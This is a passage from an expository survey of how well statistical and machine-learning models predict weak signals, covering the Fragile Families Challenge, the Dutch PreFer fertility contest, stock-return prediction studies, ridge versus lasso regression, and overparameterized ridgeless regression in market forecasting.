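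These stories are plausible, but the families told them years later, and you can usually find some surprising event before a surprising outcome. Other children lose a father and keep their grades up. Forty interviews also can't show how much of the error each cause explains. It is more telling that the interviews turned up no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The missing influences differed from child to child, and it is almost impossible to learn the effect of a variable that matters to one family in a thousand from 1,165 children.

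Learning error is harder to see in interviews. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no, they would allow 2^12,942 combinations, so hardly any two children would be alike on all of them. An expert could simplify the problem by keeping 1,000 variables and allowing only pairs to interact, but the model would still have 500,500 coefficients.

Research on the same families can be sound even though the models predicted poorly, because most of it estimates average differences between groups. That research had produced more than 750 journal articles by 2020. With 1,459 families, a predictor that explains 0.5% of the variance has an expected t-statistic of about 2.7, which is statistically significant, but it explains far too little to forecast any one family's future.

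### Objections to treating the best score as a ceiling

The agreement among 160 teams makes it unlikely that another algorithm would have done much better on the same data. It doesn't show that 81% of the variation in grades is due to chance, because all the teams learned from the same 1,165 children, and a shortage of cases would have limited them all in the same way. In Tipton's smartphone data, for instance, ridge regression captured less than half of what the predictors could explain. Apart from sampling error, the best hold-out score is a lower bound on how much the predictors can explain.

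Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object more generally that nobody can know when all the error that better knowledge could remove has gone, leaving only error due to inherent randomness. On this view, no contest can locate a ceiling on predictive accuracy, however many teams take part. This is logically right, but it matters less for a practical decision, such as whether a child-protection agency should buy a complex model, because the agency has to use the data and methods that exist. Salganik and colleagues claim only practical limits "in some settings", and advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one before paying for it.

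A different kind of data may also contain more signal. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognition and education, and its predictions were about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or better. Essays directly sample the ability being predicted, which most survey answers reflect only indirectly. Lundberg and colleagues expect related exceptions where an earlier measure of an outcome predicts it well, or where the forecast covers a very short time.

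Other survey evidence is as discouraging as the Challenge. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best combination of algorithms used basic social and demographic facts to predict people's age at death, with a hold-out R² of 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports the same difficulty for hundreds of outcomes, compared with the Challenge's six.

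### Four million training cases

PreFer, a contest in the Netherlands, tested whether the number of cases was the obstacle to prediction. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a detailed survey with 987 training cases, and others used government registers on income, work, housing and family ties, with about four million. The organisers put each household entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that one partner's outcome could not reveal the other's. They still found one possible leak, connected with how the statistics office identifies unmarried couples.

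The teams' score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 score of 0.59. The table's row for predicting a birth for everyone uses the same formula, with a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of people who had a child.

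| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| F1, predicting a birth for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| F1, regression on basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1, regression on stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | not available |
| F1, best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |

On both datasets, the best model scored three times as high as the demographic regression. But that regression is a weak baseline, since it scores lower than predicting a birth for everyone. It predicted a birth only when the estimated probability exceeded 50%, which is rare for an event that happens to 15% of people, whereas several teams tuned their cut-off to raise F1. The regression on intentions is a much stronger baseline. It uses people's answers on one topic, whether and when they expect to have a child, and only 38% of the survey models beat it. The best survey score also includes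 some luck, because it is the highest of 69 submissions on a hold-out of 395 people. The organisers limited each participant to five submissions to reduce overfitting to that hold-out.

Training on more people raised the best register model's F1 from 0.50, on a sample the size of the survey, to 0.59 on the full data, with little gain beyond about 100,000 people. The two datasets have different birth rates, which affects F1, so Sivak and colleagues also compared the best models on the same people, those in the survey's hold-out. The register model had the larger squared error there, despite its four million training cases. Adding its predictions to the survey model as an extra variable raised that model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, in a version retrained on people with both kinds of data. The registers therefore held some information that the survey lacked, but nothing in them could replace asking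 people about their plans.

PreFer also offers a partial answer to Yan and Rahal, because reproductive biology gives an outside estimate of chance. The organisers simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intention affected births:

1. They drew people at random from the real survey respondents, keeping each person's age, partnership status and stated intention.
2. Partnered people who wanted a child tried to conceive every month, with chances of conception and of a live birth that depended on age. Nobody else had a child, except for a small number of births after failed contraception.
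3. They fitted a regression on the three facts to part of the simulated data and scored it on the rest.

This regression included every factor that mattered in the simulation except luck. It scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey version, depending on how many births come from failed contraception, and between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register version. The real models scored well below that, so chance in conception and pregnancy accounts for only part of their error. The rest could come from missing variables, weak methods or other kinds of chance, such as a couple breaking up. The simulated ceiling could be too low, because better medical data might predict some of the fertility differences that the simulation treats as luck, or too high, because real people change their minds and the simulated ones don't.

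In PreFer, a fine-tuned version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the 0.59 of an ordinary ensemble of boosted trees. Advocates of newer methods had hoped that large registers would favour models that read a life as a sequence of events. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) trained on Danish registers, and reported that highly detailed data gave "a different picture" of predictability from the Challenge. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts a language model to survey histories of about 65,000 people and reports beating traditional models across 18 tasks. Neither paper's result comes from a contest like PreFer, in which rival teams tried to make the traditional models as good as possible.

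## Returns of individual stocks: learning from hundreds of weak predictors

PreFer's teams had four million training cases but gained little from having more than about 100,000. Predicting stock returns is a harder version of the same problem. A model can learn from millions of past monthly returns, yet the best models explain less than half a percent of the variation in new ones, so small estimation errors can outweigh the predictive signal the model has learned.

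### Why returns are nearly all noise

According to the investment firm AQR, signals in markets stay weak because trading on a signal uses it up, and after that only unexpected news moves the price. Suppose a share costs $100 and some traders learn that it will be worth $105 in a month. They buy immediately, which pushes the price up until the remaining gain barely covers their costs and risk, say at $104.50. Someone forecasting the next month's return then has only about 0.5% left to predict.

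Kelly and Xiu attribute the remaining predictability to market inefficiencies and to changes in the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. If the predictable part of a monthly return has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the part driven by news has a standard deviation of 10 points, the SNR is 0.0025 and the highest possible R² is about 0.25%.

### Sixty years of stocks in time order

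The best-known test of machine learning on this problem is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018; journal version 2020). They forecast monthly returns above the risk-free rate for almost 30,000 US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016, with an average of more than 6,200 stocks a month.

They started with 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size, recent returns and ratio of accounting value to market value. They also multiplied each characteristic by each of eight measures of the economy, because a characteristic may matter more in some conditions than in others. Adding 74 industry indicators gave 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 predictors. To keep future information out, they assumed that quarterly accounts reached investors after at least four months and annual accounts after at least six.

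Because the data are ordered in time, they split them by date:

1. Fit each model on 1957–1974, once for every candidate setting.
2. Forecast 1975–1986 with each version and keep the setting with the lowest error.
3. Use that version to forecast every month of 1987.
4. Move forward a year. Train on 1957–1975, validate on 1976–1987 and forecast 1988.
5. Continue until 2016, which gives 30 years of test forecasts.

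The training period grows by a year each time, while the validation period stays 12 years long and moves forward. The drawback of this order is that only the training years determine a model's coefficients, so the model that forecasts 2016 uses coefficients learned from data ending in 2003.

The baseline is a forecast of zero for every stock in every month. A stock's own historical average return is so noisy that a forecast of zero easily beats it. Using the historical average as the baseline would raise every model's R² by about three percentage points, many times the differences between the models.

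The table gives the out-of-sample R² for all stocks and for the 1,000 largest each month. The last column gives the annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation) of a portfolio that buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight.

| Model | R², all stocks | R², largest 1,000 | Sharpe ratio |
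|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 920 predictors | −3.46% | −11.28% | not reported |
| Least squares, three predictors | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.61 |
| Elastic net | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| Separate curve for each predictor | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.76 |
| Principal components | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.88 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27% | −0.14% | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.63% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.52% | 0.81 |
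| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% | 1.17 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.39% | 0.62% | 1.16 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, four layers | 0.39% | 0.67% | 1.35 |
| Neural network, five layers | 0.36% | 0.64% | 1.15 |

Least squares on all 920 predictors did far worse than forecasting zero, with a squared error 3.46% higher. With a million independent observations, estimating 920 coefficients would add only about 0.1% of the noise variance to the error. We would expect a loss of 3.46% with fewer than 30,000 independent observations, yet the later training sets held millions of monthly returns. Stocks rise and fall together, so a thousand returns from the same month carry much less information than a thousand unrelated cases. Changes in the market over the decades probably added to the loss.

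The elastic net, whose penalty combines those of ridge and the lasso, corrected the overfitting by dropping most predictors. In the first ten test years it usually kept fewer than five. Principal components regression and partial least squares did better by merging the 920 predictors into a few weighted averages. Letting each predictor's effect follow a curve instead of a straight line did not improve on these results. The trees and networks improved on the linear models because they also allow interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on another. For example, stocks that fell last month tend to recover, and in the three-layer network this effect was strongest among small companies.

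The successful flexible models were small by the standards of other fields. The trees had fewer than six leaves on average, and the networks did not improve beyond three hidden layers, which had 32, 16 and 8 units. Even that network has about 30,000 weights. Gu and colleagues restrained it in several ways, including early stopping, which halts training once the validation error starts to rise.

The evidence that regularised models beat unrestricted least squares is strong, but the evidence that networks beat the better linear models is only suggestive. Because errors in the same month are related, the test uses 360 months rather than two million separate cases. Comparing the three-layer network with the three-predictor regression gives a t-statistic of 2.13, below the threshold of 2.64 that Gu and colleagues set after allowing for twelve comparisons. Comparing the network with principal components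 gives only 1.19.

### What an R² of 0.4% is worth

An investor who adjusts a holding according to a forecast can expect a Sharpe ratio of

√((S² + R²) / (1 − R²))

where S is the Sharpe ratio from simply holding the asset, and both ratios cover one month. For a stock with no average excess return and an R² of 0.4%, this comes to 0.063 a month, or 0.22 a year, which is hardly worth having. But the noise in unrelated stocks cancels while the gains add up. Twenty-five such stocks would give 0.22 × √25 = 1.1, about twice the 0.51 that the whole US market earned over the test period.

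Real stocks tend to move together, so holding thousands of them helps much less than this formula suggests. The portfolio based on the four-layer network still earned an average of 2.3% a month before costs. Such a portfolio also depends only on how the stocks are ranked, so it isn't harmed by errors in the overall size of the forecasts, like those of least squares in Tipton's smartphone data.

### Using every predictor a little, or choosing a few

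Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, ask which kinds of regularisation still work when each predictor's effect is too small to detect. Their theory assumes that the number of predictors is comparable to or larger than the number of observations, and that the total signal shrinks as the data grow. They call signals weak when the error from always forecasting zero approaches that of the best possible method. Ridge and the lasso can both match the zero forecast's error with a large enough penalty, so Shen and Xiu examine the small differences that remain.

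A simplified case shows the mechanism. Take p predictors, each with variance 1 and all uncorrelated in the sample, n observations and a noise variance of 1. Ridge then multiplies every least squares coefficient by the same factor s, between 0 and 1. Compared with a perfect forecast, it adds an expected error of

(1 − s)² × SNR + s² × p / n

The first term is the signal that shrinkage throws away, and the second is the estimation noise that gets through. The zero forecast (s = 0) has an added error equal to the SNR, and least squares (s = 1) has p / n. The best choice is

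s = SNR / (SNR + p / n)

and it beats the zero forecast by SNR² / (SNR + p / n), which is always positive. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) derives the same rule for the penalty in large samples: the best penalty grows in inverse proportion to the strength of the signal.

With 1,000 predictors, 10,000 observations and an SNR of 0.01, the shrinkage factor s is 0.09. Ridge keeps all 1,000 predictors but shrinks their coefficients to 9% of the least-squares estimates, which leaves about 91 effective degrees of freedom. Its out-of-sample R² is about 0.09%, compared with −9% for least squares and 1% for a forecast that uses the true coefficients.

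The lasso performs badly on the same data. If the 1,000 coefficients are equally large, each has an expected t-statistic of only 0.32. In this simplified case, the lasso drops every coefficient below a cut-off and pulls the others towards zero by the same amount. With a cut-off of two standard errors, it keeps a predictor with a real effect 5.6% of the time and a useless one 4.6% of the time, so it barely separates them. Nearly one in five of the real predictors it keeps has the wrong sign. The R² is about −0.06%. Raising the cut-off removes signal along with noise, until every forecast is zero. Shen and Xiu prove that, in their weak-signal setting, no choice of penalty lets the lasso beat a forecast of zero, whereas ridge beats it over a broad range of penalties.

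Their result holds even if most of the predictors are useless, because ridge's gain in the formula above depends only on the total signal, not on how many predictors share it. The lasso works well only when the signal is concentrated enough for individual predictors to be detected. If one predictor carried the whole SNR of 0.01, its expected t-statistic would be 10 and the lasso would recover most of the signal, while ridge would still get an R² of 0.09%. Gu and colleagues simulated returns in which three of 200 predictors mattered and the highest achievable R² was about 5.5%. The lasso reached 4.25% and ridge 3.39%. A small R² therefore does not by itself favour ridge, because the better method depends on whether there are enough data to detect the individual predictors.

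*The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) finds that ridge does best when no effect is exactly zero, and that the lasso is the most robust across a wide range of intermediate situations. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) describes a low-signal case with correlated useful predictors in which choosing a subset and then shrinking its coefficients beats both the zero forecast and selection alone. So selection can work on weak signals if the method also shrinks the selected coefficients.

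Shen and Xiu also prove that ordinary cross-validation finds a nearly optimal ridge penalty in their setting if the observations are independent and the sample is large. The choice is less reliable in smaller samples. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 500 observations, 300 predictors and a highest possible R² of 5%. A fifth of the predictors carried the signal. Cross-validated ridge beat the zero forecast in most datasets, but its median gain was only about 0.2% of the noise variance. The lasso's median gain was zero, and in 360 datasets it was equivalent to the zero forecast.

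### Forests, boosted trees and networks

Shen and Xiu found the same divide among flexible models in simulations of the same size. When the highest possible R² was 5%, random forests beat a forecast of zero in more than half of the datasets, while boosted trees struggled. The forests used all 300 predictors on average, and the boosted trees used only 28. Boosting builds each small tree on whichever predictors look best, so it tends to concentrate on a few, as the lasso does. Shen and Xiu call their interpretation of these simulations partly speculative. Neural networks with a ridge-type penalty on their weights usually beat zero, and those with a lasso-type penalty did notably worse. When the highest possible R² was 50%, the choice of method mattered much less, and all of these methods beat zero comfortably.

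They then compared the methods on six economic datasets, two of them with a second, stricter baseline. The figures are out-of-sample R² in percent.

| Outcome | Baseline | Ridge | Lasso | Forest | Boosted trees | Network, ridge penalty | Network, lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market return, yearly | Historical average | 0.80 | −12.19 | 1.30 | −14.21 | 1.41 | −10.31 |
| Individual stock returns, monthly | Zero | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
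| US industrial production | Average | 15.29 | 15.40 | 25.04 | 16.44 | 16.94 | 19.09 |
| US industrial production | Its own past growth | 3.49 | 3.69 | 9.08 | 1.11 | 7.09 | 5.39 |
| Economic growth of 90 countries | Average | 6.58 | −14.58 | 9.03 | 1.28 | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| Murder rates in US states | Small benchmark model | 0.48 | −1.01 | −1.75 | −5.07 | 0.49 | −6.77 |
| Court rulings on property seizures | Average | 26.27 | 20.37 | 27.69 | 16.44 | 23.87 | 23.37 |
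| Court rulings on property seizures | Two facts about the caseload | 1.89 | −3.43 | 2.86 | −6.45 | 1.11 | −1.73 |

Unrestricted least squares had a negative R² in every row, as low as −147 (−14,724%) for the court rulings. Methods that spread their weight over many predictors usually did better than those that concentrate on a few, but the lasso matched ridge on industrial production, and the forest did worse than the baseline on murder rates. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between splits of the data. Ridge's 0.48% on murder rates has a standard deviation of 0.84 points across splits.

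A stricter baseline showed that some signals were weaker than they had seemed. Every method predicted court rulings well compared with a baseline that predicted the average, but most of the gain disappeared once the baseline included two facts about each court's caseload. The four-variable benchmark in the Fragile Families Challenge likewise removed most of the complex models' gain.

The murder-rate data also show how easily a lasso can mislead when it selects no variables, because the result looks like proof that none of them matters. An earlier study's lasso selected none of 284 control variables, but ridge's small gain weakly suggests that many of them matter a little.

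Boosted trees had an R² of −0.30% here and 0.34% in the study by Gu and colleagues, although both studies used the same 920 predictors and Xiu worked on both. The later study added five years of data and used different settings. The gap of 0.64 percentage points is larger than nearly all the differences between methods in either study, so the ranking of individual methods depends heavily on how researchers implement them. Even with the negative R², a portfolio built on the boosted trees had a Sharpe ratio of 0.80, because the forecasts still helped somewhat to rank the stocks by return. The Sharpe ratio was 1.64 for ridge and 2.13 for the network with a ridge-type penalty. All three portfolios weighted stocks equally.

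### Averaging as a guard

Training a neural network starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data give different forecasts. Part of the difference is noise that each run happened to fit. Gu and colleagues trained every network ten times from different starting points and averaged the forecasts. If each forecast has variance v, and any two of them have a correlation of r, the average of B forecasts has variance

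v × (r + (1 − r) / B)

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, averaging ten runs cuts the variance by 45% and leaves the bias unchanged. More runs could cut the variance by at most 50%, because all the runs use the same training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes.

Averaging across different methods also helps. A plain average of the methods behind the 11 machine-learning portfolios had an R² of 0.43%, slightly above the best single network's. Averaging also avoids the hindsight involved in quoting the best row of the earlier table, since nobody in 1987 knew that three or four layers would work best over the next 30 years. When Gu and colleagues instead picked a method for each test year by its validation score, the R² was 0.45%, but the Sharpe ratio was lower than the four-layer network's.

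Random forests average many trees, and they also limit each split to a random subset of the predictors. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that this restriction acts like the shrinkage penalty in ridge or the lasso, and that it makes forests especially suitable for low-SNR data. Allowing fewer predictors at each split lowers a forest's effective degrees of freedom, because each split has fewer candidates to search. By the rule for the largest of many useless t-statistics, a split that can choose among 920 useless predictors will find one with a t-statistic of up to about 3.7. With only 30 to choose from, the figure is about 2.6, so the tree fits less noise.

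The size of the groups matters at least as much. In the house-price data, a home's own price had nearly half the weight in its fitted value, which did no harm because the signal was strong. In the stock data, validation led to trees with fewer than six groups. With 6,200 stocks a month, a group would contain about a thousand stocks from every month of the training period, so no single return has much influence on a forecast.

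### Predictors chosen with hindsight

Gu and colleagues kept the test years out of the fitting and tuning, but they took their 94 characteristics from published research, much of it from after 1987. Researchers published work on those characteristics because the characteristics had predicted returns in data that overlap with the test period. Using them is like choosing genes with data from all the patients before cross-validating. Splitting the data by date cannot remove the problem, because information from the test period had already influenced the choice of characteristics.

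An extreme example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a researcher has 18,000 useless signals and keeps the 94 with the largest t-statistics over the full 60 years. Their average t-statistic would be about 3.1, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for a portfolio based on one signal. If the signals are unrelated, a portfolio combining all 94 would have a Sharpe ratio of nearly 4 in the training, validation and test years alike, so the time-ordered procedure would not reveal the problem.

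Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, tested how much the curated list contributes. They built more than 18,000 signals by mechanically combining items from companies' financial statements, whether or not anyone had published the resulting signals. They then trained boosted trees and neural networks in the same time-ordered way as Gu and colleagues and compared the portfolios. The table shows monthly returns with annual Sharpe ratios in brackets.

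| | Uncurated signals | Gu and colleagues' predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, stocks weighted equally | 0.95% (1.02) | 2.14% (1.73) |
| Boosted trees, weighted by company size | 0.40% (0.30) | 0.99% (0.81) |
| Networks, stocks weighted equally | 0.80–1.17% (0.74–1.16) | 3.33% (2.45) |
| Networks, weighted by company size | 0.21–0.74% (0.16–0.70) | 2.26% (1.35) |

Li and colleagues checked that errors in their own code had not caused their results. When they gave the same models published predictors instead, the Sharpe ratios of the equal-weighted portfolios rose to between 2.2 and 3.6.

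Hindsight is only one explanation for the gap. A published characteristic usually has some economic reasoning behind it, and an investor in 1987 could have used the same reasoning to ignore most of the 18,000 signals. Li and colleagues put the weight on this second explanation, and cite an estimate that publication bias inflates the returns of published predictors by only around 12%. They also show that the uncurated signals contained more than the machine-learning models extracted. A much cruder strategy did better:

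1. For each signal, form a portfolio that buys stocks at one end of its range and bets against those at the other.
2. Every year, rank the signals by the t-statistic of their portfolios' past returns, adjusted for common risks and using only data available by then.
3. Buy equal amounts of the portfolios in the top tenth and bet against those in the bottom tenth.

This strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 with stocks weighted equally and 1.17 with stocks weighted by company size, compared with 1.02 and 0.30 for boosted trees on the same signals. Each tenth contains about 1,800 signals, so the strategy gives each of many weak signals a little weight, as ridge does. It also involves hindsight, because Li and colleagues adapted it from a 2017 paper on the same kind of signals.

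Past returns gave a similar result. Boosted trees that used ten years of monthly returns had a Sharpe ratio, with equal weights, of 1.04 without the latest month and 1.77 with it. An earlier study that used only the latest 24 months reported 2.96, and an investor could plausibly have chosen that window in advance. Ruling out predictors before seeing their results can therefore improve performance a lot, but a backtest can't show how much of that improvement an investor could have achieved at the time.

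### Trading costs and the choice of target

None of these Sharpe ratios account for trading costs. The portfolio based on the four-layer network, weighted by company size, traded about $1.27 of stock a month for every dollar it held on each side. At a cost of 0.5% per dollar traded, its monthly return would fall from 2.26% to about 1.6%, and a cost of 1.8% would eliminate it. Boosted trees earned only 0.40% a month on the uncurated signals, and a cost of 0.28% per dollar traded would eliminate that return if the portfolio traded as much as the boosted-tree portfolio of Gu and colleagues did.

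Turnover is high because the strongest predictors in every method were recent price movements, which change from month to month, and because the models were trained to minimise squared forecast error, which does not account for trading costs.

The models also count every stock's error equally, although the smallest fifth of companies make up only about 3% of the market's value. That helps explain why portfolios with equal weights look so good. The four-layer network's Sharpe ratio is 2.45 with equal weights, 1.69 when small companies are left out and 1.35 when larger companies get more weight. The last figure is the most realistic, because a large investor can't buy much of a tiny company without moving its price.

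Forecasting returns over a year instead of a month raises the three-layer network's R² from 0.40% to 3.40%. Most of the increase comes from adding up monthly returns. If a stock's expected return stays the same for 12 months, the predictable part of its yearly return has 144 times the monthly variance, while independent monthly noise has only 12 times, so the SNR rises up to twelvefold. Yearly forecasts also need less trading, but the higher R² is not stronger evidence that the network can predict returns, because 30 years of test data contain only 30 separate years.

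### Old data in a changing market

Unlike a model that recognises images, a model that predicts returns can change the returns themselves once enough investors use it. Regulation and technology also change markets. Gu and colleagues found that betting against the stocks with the lowest forecasts earned essentially nothing after 2000, whichever model made the forecasts. The predictability that Martin and Nagel found in past prices had also faded.

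Weak signals call for long training periods, and a changing market makes old data misleading. Suppose the true relationship between predictors and returns drifts at random, adding an amount D to the squared error of an unchanged model every month. For a model with p coefficients, fitted with equal weight to the last n observations, one per month, and with a noise variance of 1, the error added is roughly

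p / n + D × n / 3

The first term is the error from having too little data, and the second is the error from using stale data. Their sum is lowest when n equals √(3p / D), so a model with four times as many coefficients needs a window twice as long, and even then its added error is twice as large. The larger model is worth using only if it captures enough extra signal to make up for the increase in error.

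Gu and colleagues used an expanding window, which always starts in 1957 and weights the oldest month as heavily as the newest. A rolling window drops old data, but researchers have to guess how long it should be. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, choose the model and the window together, because the best window for a simple model is too short for a complex one. Their method compares combinations of model and window in a tournament, and it adapts the scoring because the validation data change over time too. A long validation period includes conditions that no longer apply, while a short one makes the outcome depend mostly on luck.

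Over three decades of US data, the method of Capponi and colleagues improved the out-of-sample R² on industry portfolios by 14% compared with fixed windows and models that switch between market regimes. The gains were large in recessions, when one would expect older data to be least relevant. The improvement is relative, so an R² of 1% would become 1.14%. Industry portfolios are also easier to predict than single stocks because much of the noise in individual companies cancels within them.

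## Market returns: 12,000 parameters fitted to 12 months

Forecasting the return of the whole stock market avoids the noise of individual companies, but the market has only one return a month, so ninety years of data contain 1,080 observations. The usual baseline is the historical average, the mean of all past returns. It is hard to beat because, with 40 years of monthly data, estimating it adds only 1/480, or 0.2%, of the noise variance to the mean squared forecast error.

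Goyal and Welch (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the standard predictors of the US market, such as the dividend-price ratio and interest rates, against this baseline. Most did worse than the baseline out-of-sample. In 2024, Goyal and Welch updated the study with Zafirov and reached the same conclusion. The predictors did especially poorly after 1974. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, attributed the poor performance to data mining, since many predictors had forecast returns only in the samples of the studies that introduced them.

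Even a real predictor that explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns improves forecasts very little, because estimating its effect from 20 years of data adds forecast error equal to about 0.4% of the noise variance. Fitting 15 such predictors together would add 6.7%. On this reasoning, a forecaster should use few predictors and as many years of data as possible.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) trained regressions on as little as 12 months of data with up to 12,000 predictors, and reported that performance improved as the number of predictors grew. The *Journal of Finance* published their paper, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, in 2024, and economists still disagree about what it shows.

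### How a model can fit every point and still predict

With more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Ridgeless regression, the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

As predictors are added, the error of such a model on new data follows the double-descent pattern. It rises steeply as the number of predictors approaches the number of observations, because only one set of coefficients then fits the data exactly, and that set usually includes huge values. Beyond that point the error falls again, because the model can spread the same fit over more, smaller coefficients.

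Hastie and colleagues, in their work on ridgeless regression, give the exact error for large samples when the predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let γ be the number of predictors per observation. For γ above 1, the error added to that of a perfect forecast is

variance of signal × (1 − 1/γ) + variance of noise / (γ − 1)

The first term is bias, which arises because the training data cover only n of the p possible directions and the model misses the signal in the others. The second term is variance, which shrinks as predictors are added.

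A forecast of zero has an added error equal to the variance of the signal. Ridgeless regression beats it only if

SNR > γ / (γ − 1)

The right-hand side is always greater than 1, so in this setting an interpolating model never beats a zero forecast when the SNR is 1 or less. The table gives the added error as a multiple of the noise variance.

| Predictors per observation | SNR of 5 | SNR of 0.01 |
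|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.011 |
| Forecast of zero | 5.0 | 0.010 |

The second descent appears in both columns, so the curve's shape is not evidence of a signal. With an SNR of 0.01, the error falls from 10 to 0.011 even though the model learns practically nothing. At 1,000 predictors per observation, a new month's predictors have almost nothing in common with those of any training month, so the forecasts are close to zero. Overfitting therefore does little harm, but the forecasts aren't useful.

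Researchers call overfitting benign when an interpolating model still predicts almost as well as possible, tempered when it does somewhat worse, and catastrophic when it fails altogether. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compares methods that fit 4,096 training labels almost perfectly, although about 15% of the labels are wrong. On new cases, a full-depth decision tree makes mistakes 13.1 percentage points more often than the best possible rule, and a random forest only 0.5 points more often. The gap is 0.1 points for a purpose-built rule that returns the stored label for any training input and otherwise takes a majority vote among similar cases. These methods all memorise the wrong labels but differ in how much those labels affect predictions for new inputs. That task has a strong signal, though, so a method can predict well if it limits the effect of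 the wrong labels.

Hastie and colleagues also describe cases in which the largest model is the best. If the predictors are many noisy measurements of a few underlying factors, each extra predictor helps to estimate those factors, and the error can keep falling as predictors are added. The version they plot has no noise in the outcome, whereas stock returns are very noisy.

### Turning 15 predictors into 12,000

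Kelly and colleagues started with 14 of the predictors that Goyal and Welch had studied and added the previous month's market return. Their procedure, at its most extreme, was:

1. Draw 15 random weights from a bell curve and use them to combine the 15 predictors into one number. Double it, then take its sine and its cosine. This gives two new predictors, called random Fourier features.
2. Repeat with new random weights until there are 12,000 features.
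3. Regress the last 12 monthly market returns on the features, with a ridge penalty that can be close to zero, and forecast the next month.
4. Take a position in the market proportional to the forecast, then move forward a month.
5. Repeat everything with 1,000 different sets of random weights and average the performance.

The features contain no information beyond the original 15 predictors. They let a linear regression fit curves and interactions.

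The theoretical argument for using so many parameters is that a small model is misspecified. Nobody knows the right form of the relationship between the predictors and returns, so a small model is bound to leave out part of what determines returns. Adding features captures more of the signal, and shrinkage keeps the variance under control. The shrinkage can come from an explicit penalty or from ridgeless regression's tendency toward small coefficients.

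An extension of the formula by Hastie and colleagues in Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, makes it possible to work through a simple case. Suppose the signal is spread evenly over a large set of uncorrelated predictors, C of them per observation, and the model uses only γ per observation. Once γ is above 1, the added error comes to

variance of signal × (1 − 1/C) + (variance of noise + variance of the signal left out) / (γ − 1)

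Only the second term depends on how many predictors the model uses, and it falls with each one added. So beyond the interpolation point, a larger model is always better, as Kelly and colleagues argue. With 12 months of training data, 12,000 relevant predictors and an SNR of 0.01, the out-of-sample R² against a zero forecast is −11% with 120 predictors, −1% with 1,200 and −0.1% with all 12,000. Even the largest model is still slightly worse than forecasting zero.

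Kelly and colleagues judged their forecasts mainly by the returns of the timing strategy. That is a more lenient test than squared error: the boosted trees had a Sharpe ratio of 0.80 on individual stocks despite a negative R². With a well-chosen penalty, a model can also beat a forecast of zero on squared error, as Shen and Xiu proved for ridge regression with weak signals. The theory therefore supports a general preference for large, shrunken models over small, incomplete ones, but it does not establish how much a model can learn from 12 returns.

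### What the model does with 12 returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, rewrote the forecast in a form that shows what the regression does. Whenever a ridgeless regression has more predictors than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

forecast = w₁ × last month's return + w₂ × the return before that + … + w₁₂ × the return 12 months ago

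The weights depend only on the predictors, so past returns can affect them only through predictors that are built from returns or prices, such as last month's return and the dividend-price ratio. Roughly, a month gets a large weight if its predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random Fourier features, the resemblance between two months comes very close to

similarity = e^(−2 × d²)

where d is the distance between their values of the 15 original predictors. Two months at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61, and at a distance of 1.5 it is only 0.01. The 12,000 features are thus an indirect way of computing 12 similarities. Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window, which breaks the exact formula, but a small adjustment to it reproduces the weight on the latest return with a correlation of 0.99.

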